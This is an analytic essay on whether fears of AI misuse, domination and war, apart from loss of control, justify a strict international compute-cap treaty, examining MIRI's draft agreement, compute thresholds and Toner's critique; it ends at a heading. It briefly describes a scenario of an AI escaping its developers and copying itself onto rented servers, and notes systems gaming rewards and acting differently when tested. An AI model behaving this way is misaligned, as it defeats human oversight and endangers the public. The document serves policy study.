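# Do misuse, domination and war justify the same AI treaty as fear of losing control of AI?

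## The question and the terms it uses

A global treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would be a binding agreement in which states accept limits on how they, and the companies under their law, build or use AI. Twenty-two leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, in September 2026. "Frontier" models are the most capable at a given time. The signatories asked United Nations members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The next day Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). In November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged member states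 to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

The best-known case for a strict AI treaty, one that caps computing power and limits development, rests on the fear that advanced AI will escape human control. Other people expect AI to follow instructions but worry that criminals could misuse it, a government could use it to gain supremacy, or rival powers could go to war over it. It is not obvious that these dangers call for the same treaty, since rules on use, export controls and shared access might be enough.

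### Two fears at one negotiating table

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) sketched two futures that separate the fears. They presented these futures as plausible stories, not forecasts.

In one scenario, AI systems do much of the AI research by the late 2020s, and the United States and China each run a national AI project. One system breaks out of its developers' security, copies itself onto rented servers and carries out a cyberattack that kills hundreds of people. Governments manage to delete every copy. Both countries would now like to stop, but each fears that the other will carry on, so they agree to restrict the size of new training runs and to check on each other.

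In the other story, an American company, working with its government, builds an AI system that behaves as intended and can do almost any job a person can do remotely. The United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips at the time. China fears that whoever controls the system will use it to quickly build a far more powerful one, and threatens war. Most of the obligations in the resulting deal fall on the United States. China verifies that American development is moving slowly, and may also receive older American models or a share of the economic gains.

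Suppose two governments are negotiating a treaty today, one afraid of losing control of AI and the other afraid of what its rival would do with it. They might well agree on the first article, a limit on training, but after that they would start to disagree. The first government wants inspectors everywhere, since a rogue system could come out of any data centre, and it would lift the limits once researchers could show that advanced AI is safe. The second mainly wants inspectors in its rival's data centres. A breakthrough in AI safety would not reassure it much, because the rival's systems would then obey the rival more reliably.

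Loose wording can hide this gap for a while. The signatories of the September declaration wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", but did not specify which humans. A prime minister worried about runaway software and one worried about a handful of foreign companies can both sign that sentence. Agreement gets harder once the text has to contain a number and a list of sites to inspect.

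### Models, training and alignment

An AI model is a computer program that takes in text, images or other data and produces predictions, decisions or new content. Its developers write little of it by hand. Instead, they train it by showing it examples and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine how it responds. Running the finished model is a separate activity called inference. The distinction matters for a treaty because a rule on training does not restrict the use of models that already exist.

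The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Most leading developers keep their models' weights secret and sell access to the models. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer has no practical way to recall copies once they circulate.

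Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or operators intend. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain why this is hard. Developers reward a system for behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to get the reward. Developers can also see what a system does but mostly do not know why. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training but lead to different behaviour outside it. Some recent systems can also tell when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

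Superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, would raise the stakes. Rendall and colleagues still described it in October 2026 as a theoretical possibility. A pessimist here is someone who expects alignment to be so hard that building superintelligence soon would probably end in loss of control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, takes this view and treats loss of control as the default outcome. An optimist expects developers to solve alignment in the ordinary course of their work. Experts are far from agreement. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

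Optimism in this sense concerns whether the machine obeys and leaves open whom it obeys. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that misalignment can refer to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. These intentions can easily conflict. For example, a model aligned with its developer will refuse to help a customer build a bomb but will help the developer carry out a coup. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a very capable system that faithfully serves people with malicious or merely thoughtless goals will work towards bad outcomes, and that plausibly nobody deserves to be trusted with that much power. Rendall and colleagues add that states are likely to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's.

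### Three reasons that do not depend on alignment

An alignment-independent rationale is a reason for AI rules that holds even if every AI system does what its operators want. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) defend the general idea in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that some problems will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and that some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only in advance. They therefore reject what they call the "all or nothing" view, that humanity either fails at alignment and loses everything or succeeds and lets aligned AI solve the remaining problems.

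The misuse rationale is the concern that criminals, terrorists or hostile groups will use obedient AI to cause mass harm. For example, a small group might download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and follow its instructions to make a pathogen.

The dominance rationale concerns the danger that one state, firm or faction will use obedient AI to overpower everyone else. A government might use superintelligence to locate a rival's nuclear submarines and then dictate terms. Within a country, a president or chief executive could use obedient AI against domestic opponents.

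The stability rationale concerns the risk that competition over AI might start a war, regardless of who would have won the competition. A government that sees a rival's programme pulling ahead might strike the rival's data centres while it still can. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear power would readily attack another over an AI programme. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose status is already disputed.

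Domination and war are separate dangers, though people often treat them as one because fear of domination is a possible cause of war. Even if the leading state would never abuse its lead, a rival that does not believe this may attack. A state could also take over so fast that nobody has time to resist, which would be domination without war. Misuse involves a different kind of actor from either. Keeping AI in few hands can limit misuse but make domination easier, and spreading it more widely can have the reverse effect.

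Solving alignment might even intensify the competition. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), an analysis of coordination failures, argues that safety research can reduce the harm from a race but does not remove the pressure to race, because aligned AI still gives economic and strategic advantages to whoever has it first.

### The instruments

A development limit is any rule on what AI people may build or research. One form is a compute cap, which bans training an AI system with more than a set number of computing operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the mechanism for such a cap as a "Compute Pause Button". Another form is a research restriction, which bans a line of work at any scale. In *Statement* (2026), Aguirre, who heads the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, called for a restriction on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that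 improve AI. A third form is licensing, which requires a developer to satisfy a regulator before going ahead. Aguirre wants licences both before development and before release, but only the licence before development is a development limit in the full sense.

A use-based rule governs what people may do with AI but does not restrict its development. For example, in November 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, although neither government has explained how the arrangement will work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

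An export control is a state's restriction on selling chips, chip-making tools or models abroad. It does not require the target country's consent, so it is quick to adopt, but for the same reason the target country seldom regards it as cooperation.

Access-sharing means giving other states chips, models, revenue or a say in AI projects, often in return for restraint. Participants in the November summit in Barbados, where Guterres spoke, proposed a mild version in which countries would share regional pools of the processors that run AI.

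### When two treaties count as the same

Two treaties can both contain a compute cap and have little else in common. Five features settle whether they share a design.

The first question is what the treaty would regulate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of tamper-resistant devices that could enforce rules on AI chips, lists several options for preserving a balance of power. States could cap the inputs to training, the models' measured abilities, or the total computing power in their data centres. Each option leaves a gap. If a treaty caps only inputs, better algorithms will keep producing more capable models from the same amount of computation. If it caps abilities, a country with more chips can still gain an economic and military edge by running more copies of the permitted models.

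A treaty's strictness can range from a mild slowdown to a full stop. A fixed cap on computation becomes less strict as the computation needed for a given level of performance falls. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that this requirement was falling about threefold a year. At that rate, after two years a cap of 10^26 FLOP would permit systems that would have needed 9 × 10^26 FLOP when the treaty began.

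The parties may also differ on whether the treaty binds every state, only those with large AI industries, or in practice a single leader, as in the second of Scher and Thiergart's stories.

A treaty needs verification, which Scher and Thiergart define as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules. Whether a government signs can depend on the method. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras right away, but only if states let foreigners into their data centres. Chips that report their own location would be less intrusive, but engineers would first have to make them much harder to tamper with.

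The last feature is the exit condition, the circumstances in which the parties relax or end the limits. It tends to get the least attention in negotiations over a first article, and the two governments in the opening example disagree about it most sharply. One is waiting for a scientific result, while the other wants some assurance about its rival's power, which scientific research cannot provide.

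### The test

To find out what an alignment-independent rationale supports, we assume that AI obeys every operator, including a thief who has stolen its weights. We then ask whether each instrument still lowers the risk, whether that reduction outweighs the burdens it imposes, and whether a less burdensome instrument would work as well.

In symbols, let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe without the instrument, *q* the chance with it, *H* the harm and *C* the cost of the instrument in the same units. The second question is then whether

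(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*.

The third question changes the baseline for judging a treaty. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk is 4%, a compute cap would reduce it to 1%, and a package of lighter rules would reduce it to 2%. If states can have the lighter rules anyway, the cap can be credited with at most one percentage point of the reduction. Nobody has trustworthy values for these quantities, but the example still shows why it is wrong to compare a treaty with doing nothing, which is a common mistake.

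The treaty could delay medicines and reduce growth, and its inspectorate, with power over every large data centre, might itself be a target for anyone seeking domination. Less restrictive measures are sometimes already achievable. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Anyone who wants a compute cap to prevent war has to show what it would add to such measures.

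A rationale *requires* an instrument if no less burdensome measure would reduce the risk as much. It only *benefits* from the instrument if the instrument helps but a less burdensome measure would work as well. For example, a ban on cars would reduce bank robbery by making it harder for robbers to get away, but nobody proposes a ban for that reason.

When advocates of strict treaties address people who do not share their pessimism, they often argue only that a treaty would bring some benefit. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that the ability to halt AI development would be valuable even to those sceptical about alignment, because it would also help against terrorism and geopolitical upheaval. MIRI's later draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also rests mainly on the fear of misalignment. The MIRI team's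 ratings of four strategies allow a rough check on how far the argument to sceptics holds. In the table, "lock-in" means that harmful conditions become permanent, for instance under a stable global dictatorship. This is the closest match to the dominance rationale.

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
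| Light regulation, much as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of people who favour the halt, so they are more telling where the halt does not stand out. Three of the four strategies are rated low for misuse risk, so someone who cared only about misuse would not need a halt. On lock-in, the halt does no better than light regulation. Among the dangers that do not depend on alignment, war is the only one on which the halt rates better than every alternative, and even there the MIRI team compared it with other grand strategies, not with a package of narrower rules.

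A government that merely benefits from a cap may still sign a treaty that others have drafted, but it is likely to be among the first to leave once the cap works against its interests.

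## What pessimists want a treaty to contain, and why

The fullest draft of a strict AI treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which a team at MIRI published in November 2025. Many of its fifteen articles draw on nuclear and chemical arms control, and its overriding purpose is to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely. The team defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how much further progress would produce such a system, the parties would also give up any work that would bring it materially closer.

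### The agreement step by step

The central rule is a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. This is a low limit. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as much, and the MIRI team counted between 50 and 100 models above the line in mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could give them more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. The team would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas a developer can estimate the number of operations in advance.

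Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need permission. The developer submits its code and data beforehand, and an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. Smaller runs need no permission. The technical body can also grant exemptions, for instance for self-driving cars or medicine.

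Arithmetic is hard to police directly, so much of the agreement is about chips. Within 120 days, each state would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and place it in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. The H100 is an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits. At half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24, so a cheat with one small undeclared cluster could make little progress. The team thinks inspectors could probably locate 10,000 chips without much trouble, but that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

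Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is plausible because the supply chain is narrow. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces. Inside the data centres, inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work to check that nobody was training a forbidden model. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

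The research restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread a training run across small, scattered clusters, and more efficient AI chips. States could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Chemists could still use AI to look for drugs. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The MIRI team estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and thinks governments could keep track of many of them.

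Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. If any state tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage, the seizure of chips or military strikes on data centres. The other members would agree not to treat such a strike as aggression. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it would remain a possible target afterwards.

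An executive council makes the main decisions. At first it consists only of the United States and China, and either can block a proposal. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a council of 15 states, ten of them elected. The MIRI team argues that fewer decision-makers can respond faster, which seems right. This arrangement also lets two governments rewrite the rules for everyone else.

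The agreement has no end date, and the team thinks the halt might last decades. The team grants that a shorter pause, such as five years, could reduce the risk substantially, but considers alignment too uncertain for anyone to promise that five years would be enough.

### A forerunner and a milder relative

The 10^24 figure is older than the MIRI agreement. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban above the same level, with regulation from 10^21 FLOP. His treaty is harsher in one respect, because it prohibits possessing and using models above the limit as well as developing them. A government that signed it today would have to shut down dozens of existing models. But Miotti did not propose a ban on research. He expected better algorithms to reduce the compute needed to build dangerous systems, so he proposed a meeting in Geneva at least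 once a year to review the threshold, which he expected to come down over time.

Miotti's preamble mentions human misuse alongside uncontrolled AI, but the agency that runs the treaty may lift the ban once it has compelling evidence that it can build and deploy superintelligence safely. That condition would do little to reassure a government worried about who would control such a system.

In March 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten) proposed a milder treaty, in which crossing a compute threshold would trigger an audit. Government AI safety institutes would set the threshold and test the model during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to pause the project. The paper's survey of earlier work found little agreement on the number: treaty proposals began oversight anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, while European law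 uses 10^25 and an American executive order under Joe Biden used 10^26.

An optimist could sign this conditional treaty fairly comfortably, because if alignment is easy, models will pass the tests for loss of control and development will continue. The tests would still be useful, since Scholefield and colleagues count malicious use among the grounds for a pause. The treaty's weak point is the testing, which they concede cannot provide complete confidence that a model is safe. The audits also have a gap, because a model that obeys its government perfectly and refuses to help terrorists could pass every test and then help that government overpower its neighbours.

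### Why a fixed cap erodes

How quickly a fixed cap loosens depends on how fast better algorithms reduce the computation that a given level of ability requires. If a model needs *N* operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years developers can build an equally capable model with *N* / *r*^*t* operations. It fits under a cap of *K* operations after

*t* = log(*N* / *K*) / log(*r*) years.

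If a model needs 10^26 FLOP today and the cap is 10^24, the requirement has to fall a hundredfold for the model to fit under the cap. The table shows how long that takes at different rates of decline.

| Yearly fall in the compute required | Time until the model fits under the cap | Basis for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | Historical estimate for 2012–2023 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | Illustration, at double the historical factor |
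| 16-fold | 1.7 years | Lower estimate for 2023–2025 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | Higher estimate for 2023–2025 |

The MIRI team based its agreement on the threefold rate, which comes from data on pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. The two faster rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which analyses newer models and includes the later stages. It tracks the least training compute used to reach each level of ability, which is close to what a treaty's inspectors would want to know. It forecast a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. Our model would stay above the cap for more than six years at the slow end of that range and about ten months at the fast end, so a treaty should not rely on the 4.2-year figure.

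The limit on unmonitored chips weakens in the same way. At the threefold rate, a job that takes 16 H100s today would take about five after one year and a fifth of one after four. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, so by the fourth year some home computers could do the job and inspectors would have to start worrying about them.

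Evidence from the companies in late 2026 mostly makes the problem look worse. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of Anthropic's Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which drew on his article. Some of them advanced the frontier. If a leading model needs only 10^25 FLOP, it is ten times the MIRI cap and would fit under it after 2.1 years at the threefold rate or 1.3 years at the sixfold rate.

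Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Based on its figures, it has recommended since June 2026 that rules for large developers start at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, added that regulators should consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of single training runs. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure bad news for any agreement that depends on verifying compute. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have exceeded 10^26. That correction is fair, and Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource in AI research. A compute cap would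 therefore still slow developers down, but it would not hold them at a fixed level.

Historical rates may also be out of date. Researchers often track pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models and found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. This result can't be added to the table as a row, because loss falls when developers use more computation as well as when they find better algorithms. But it is a reason to distrust a rate whose data end in 2023.

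The one substantial counterargument is that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers in which a technique makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 only 1.1 times as efficient. A 2025 paper, discussed in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, attributes the vast majority of measured pretraining progress to a handful of such techniques. If that is right, developers stuck below 10^24 would gain less from each discovery than the table implies. They might also lose a shortcut, if today's small models owe some of their ability to training on the output of bigger ones. These effects could keep a cap effective for considerably longer, though nobody has measured how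 much longer. But a cap would also give researchers a strong incentive to look for techniques that work well at small scale.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they have become better at understanding and monitoring their models. A limit on loss holds up better against new algorithms than a limit on computing power, because a developer reaches it whether it improves the model with more chips or with better algorithms. But as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stop at the limit and still use reinforcement learning to make its model much more capable.

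The MIRI team therefore proposes restricting research to slow the discovery of new ideas. Lowering the cap every year, as Miotti suggested, would keep pace with steady progress for a while, but it would also force inspectors to monitor ever smaller clusters. It would work less well against sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation by a factor of about seven on its own, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Researchers might also find a completely different approach that needs few chips, and counting chips would then achieve very little. The team says that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that it takes no pleasure in proposing it. But it is hard to see how an agreement meant to prevent superintelligence for decades could do without such restrictions.

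### Removing the premise

If alignment turns out to be easy, so that every AI system, however capable, does what its operators want, the original argument for several clauses of the MIRI agreement no longer applies.

Pessimists want a rule that binds even the most careful developer. They think a conscientious laboratory with excellent security is nearly as dangerous as a reckless one, because neither knows how to control what it is building. If alignment is easy, the conscientious laboratory will not cause a disaster by accident. Someone worried about misuse would then have little reason to stop it, as long as it keeps its weights secure and screens its customers. Someone worried about domination might still want to stop it, because a careful developer is the most likely to end up with an extremely powerful system that works. That reason applies strongly to the leading laboratory but hardly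 at all to one in tenth place.

The low cap also becomes harder to defend if AI is obedient. The MIRI team set it low because nobody knows where the danger begins and overshooting might be irreversible. A developer that overshoots with obedient AI gets a more capable product than it expected. This could still be dangerous if the developer releases the weights, but otherwise there is usually time to restrict access before anyone misuses the model.

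The case for banning research weakens most without the fear of losing control. Pessimists think a discovery that makes training ten times cheaper brings catastrophe closer, no matter who makes it. For optimists it is mostly good news, though it may also let small groups afford dangerous abilities. However, optimists who want a compute cap for another reason, such as preventing war, cannot drop the research ban and keep the rest unchanged, because better algorithms would still let developers train more capable systems under the same cap. They would have to police research, lower the cap repeatedly, or accept that it will work for only a few years. I suspect many people who like the idea of a cap would not like any of these options.

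The length of the halt has a similar problem. The MIRI team wants to allow for decades because alignment may take that long, and without that premise there is no scientific result to wait for. The team replies that even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would want at least some years to deal with misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power. Its suggested conditions for ending the halt partly reflect this. The reply is reasonable, but it supports a halt of years rather than decades.

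A pessimist can defend the clause on military force by telling the target of a strike that its project would have killed its own citizens too. But if AI is obedient, a strike deprives the target of a real advantage and gives it a much better reason to fight back. MIRI presents the agreement as a way to avoid armed conflict, since it gives states inspections and dispute procedures to try first. Someone whose main fear is war would want to know whether those procedures prevent more strikes than the clause encourages.

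Chip tracking is the measure best justified by fears other than losing control of AI, though the details would change. Governments that fear a rival want to know how much computing power it has, and police forces want to know if a criminal group is assembling a cluster. The limit of 16 H100s exists to make a secret run of 10^24 FLOP impractically slow. Overpowering a nuclear state would take far more chips than that, so a government worried about domination could concentrate on the largest data centres, which are also the easiest to find.

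There would also still be a reason for export controls, which a state can adopt without a treaty, but they would serve a different purpose. Under the MIRI agreement, the refusal to sell chips to outsiders puts pressure on them to accept inspection, and a country that joins can normally buy chips. A state that uses export controls to stay ahead of a rival can't make the same offer, because it does not want the rival to have the chips.

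Approval for medium-sized runs falls in between. Inspectors could still use it to look for abilities that would help terrorists, but if the model itself is harmless, it seems more natural to control who uses it and for what. The MIRI team answers that monitoring how people run models is much harder than checking whether they are training new ones.

### What the appeal to sceptics needs

The MIRI team writes that "others may support a halt even if they are not concerned with misalignment". This is probably true, since people who fear for their jobs or distrust technology companies might support almost any measure that slows AI down. It is much harder to show that the other dangers justify a halt by themselves, and the team's own reasoning does not help. The team argues that humanity could probably survive the catastrophes that AI might cause as a tool. It also argues that bans are not usually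 the best way to handle dangerous technologies, but makes an exception for superintelligence because superintelligence might kill everyone.

To use invented figures, a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 800 million expected deaths, while a 10% chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 100 million people amounts to ten million. That is 80 times fewer, but still enough to justify a very burdensome treaty if nothing less burdensome worked. A government might accept almost any burden to slightly reduce a risk of extinction, but with ten million expected deaths it has to ask how much of the risk the cap would remove and whether lighter rules would remove as much.

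To persuade an optimist, a supporter of the halt would have to show that the danger grows with the scale of training, since that is what the cap restricts. They would also have to show that lighter measures clearly fall short. The MIRI team argues that better defences would not be enough because some attacks are too cheap to defend against, and it would need similar arguments against export controls and rules on use. The treaty must also not worsen the danger it is meant to reduce. A council of two governments with a veto over everyone else's AI could itself be a means of domination. Finally, the cap has to last long enough to be useful, which brings back the question of research.

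The team's most promising argument for optimists is that if a company built an aligned superintelligence under present conditions, between one and ten people might end up in control. This worry gets stronger as alignment gets easier, so it does not depend on pessimism. The team admits that its system of inspections and research controls could help an authoritarian government, but considers the race towards superintelligence far more dangerous in this respect.

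MIRI proposes reaching the agreement in three stages. The first consists of domestic chip tracking and a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The second adds secure communication channels and advance notice of major training runs, and the third adds binding limits on training. An optimist could support the first two stages but not the third, unless someone had shown by then that misuse, domination or war called for it.

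## Whether fear of misuse supports a cap on training

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, sets out the usual argument about misuse. AI systems are getting better at programming and science, and at some point this will make it much easier to hack a power grid or release a new pathogen. Enough people want to do such things that some will try. No government can reliably stop them all, and one success could kill thousands or even millions. Toner accepts these premises but not the argument's conclusion that the only remedy is to stop dangerous models from spreading.

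### How strong the premises are

There is now good evidence that AI can be misused for hacking. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) studied security fixes that Firefox's programmers had published but not yet shipped to users. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser. The attacks cost about $1,000 each and required only one click from the victim.

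The evidence on biology is thinner. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) report in *Superintelligence Strategy* that some models without safeguards already beat experts on many virology tests. Passing a written test is easier than growing a virus, but expert advice matters. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had also tried anthrax and failed because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain, a mistake a knowledgeable assistant would have pointed out.

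The step from "some will try" to catastrophe is partly arithmetic. If *n* people can use a dangerous model, a fraction *a* of them attempt a mass attack, and each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of at least one success is about

1 − (1 − *s*)^(*n* × *a*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that ten million people have access, one person in a million tries to cause a catastrophe, and each attempt has a 5% chance of success. The ten attempts then give a 40% chance of catastrophe. If only 10,000 people have access, the chance falls to about 0.05%. If everyone keeps access but better defences cut the success rate of each attempt to 0.5%, it falls to about 5%. Restricting access looks very attractive on these numbers, provided governments can do it.

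### Three ways to deny access

*Superintelligence Strategy* states the case for restriction unusually clearly, according to Toner. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, wrote it with Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. They would restrain rival states with threats of sabotage, but they consider terrorists too unpredictable to deter, so they want governments to limit what terrorists can get hold of.

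Hendrycks and colleagues would let a risky technology spread if it helps defenders more than attackers. They would limit it if it favours attackers and the harm could grow to a catastrophe. They would limit AI for biological weapons and for attacks on infrastructure on these grounds. A virus multiplies while scientists are still working on a vaccine, and power and water companies may leave software unpatched for years because they cannot switch their systems off or their supplier has gone out of business.

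They propose treating AI chips much like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence naming the buyer, and the authorities would hear about every resale. Inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. Chips could also measure signal delays to estimate their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to identify the country. They could then disable themselves if smuggled abroad.

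Hendrycks and colleagues also want AI companies to protect their models' weights from terrorists and ideologically motivated employees, but think it unrealistic to keep out a superpower's spies. Trying to do so could take years and drive away many of the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They worry more about publication than theft, because nobody can recall published weights. They suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

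The remaining measure would have companies that host models on their own computers train them to refuse dangerous requests. The companies would also filter inputs and outputs and check who their customers are. A virologist could get fuller access after proving a legitimate need. Governments would test the safeguards, but Hendrycks and colleagues prefer legal liability to licensing, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

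The plan by Hendrycks and colleagues against terrorists does not limit how large a model a legitimate company may train, and they reject a moratorium on AI development. They argue that armed forces want the abilities that would trigger the pause, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. An advocate of a cap could answer that inspectors would solve the verification problem. Still, the absence of a cap from such a thorough plan is a problem for anyone who wants to justify one by the threat of terrorism.

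### The uranium comparison

Toner's objection starts from two opposing trends. Training the most capable model costs more each year, but once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. Policy can therefore have two kinds of aim. A *frontier target* concerns the most capable systems at any given time, whatever their level of ability. A *fixed-capability target* concerns one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make smallpox in a garage.

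The risk of misuse depends on what a model can do, however it compares with the best models of the day. A model that can guide a novice through making smallpox is still dangerous three years later, when much better models exist and thousands of people can afford to train one like it.

Toner imagines that advances in nuclear technology keep reducing the amount of uranium, and the degree of enrichment, that a small bomb requires. At first, governments could watch large stocks of uranium and the plants that enrich it. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become steadily more intrusive while catching a shrinking share of bomb-makers. Real nuclear technology has not developed like this, which is one reason nuclear controls have lasted. But Toner writes that an AI task that needed a world-class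 computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

A training cap meant to prevent misuse has the same weakness, since better algorithms keep making the dangerous ability achievable within the limit. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize chips because the computation used in training closely tracks how well models do on standard tests, with a correlation above 95%. That is a good reason to expect a bigger model to beat a smaller one built with similar methods, but a government can't use it to predict how much computation today's dangerous ability will require in 2029.

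They have a better reply to Toner, who reads them as wanting to deny access indefinitely. The April 2025 version of their paper describes nonproliferation as "not a permanent solution" and says that it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. If that is their considered view, the two sides mainly disagree about how long to restrict access and how much surveillance is worth accepting to do so.

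Toner does not extend the objection to controls that target frontier AI. Export controls on chips cannot stop someone from stacking eight processors in a basement, but they can reduce the number of organisations able to assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips a frontier model may require. Chips that report on themselves are a poor defence against terrorists but might help the United States and China check an agreement about advanced AI.

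The objection also does not apply to loss of control. Societies have often adapted when bad people got new tools, but nobody has experience with machines smarter than people. A pessimist can therefore agree with everything Toner says about terrorists and still want the MIRI treaty.

Toner also suspects that some advocates of restriction talk about terrorists because an AI takeover sounds wacky. When pressed, they often turn out to fear takeover at least as much, and to want only a delay of a year or two. This seems a poor way to persuade people, because listeners hear a demand for permanent surveillance to stop hackers and reasonably object that it would not stop them.

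### Mythos Preview and its successors

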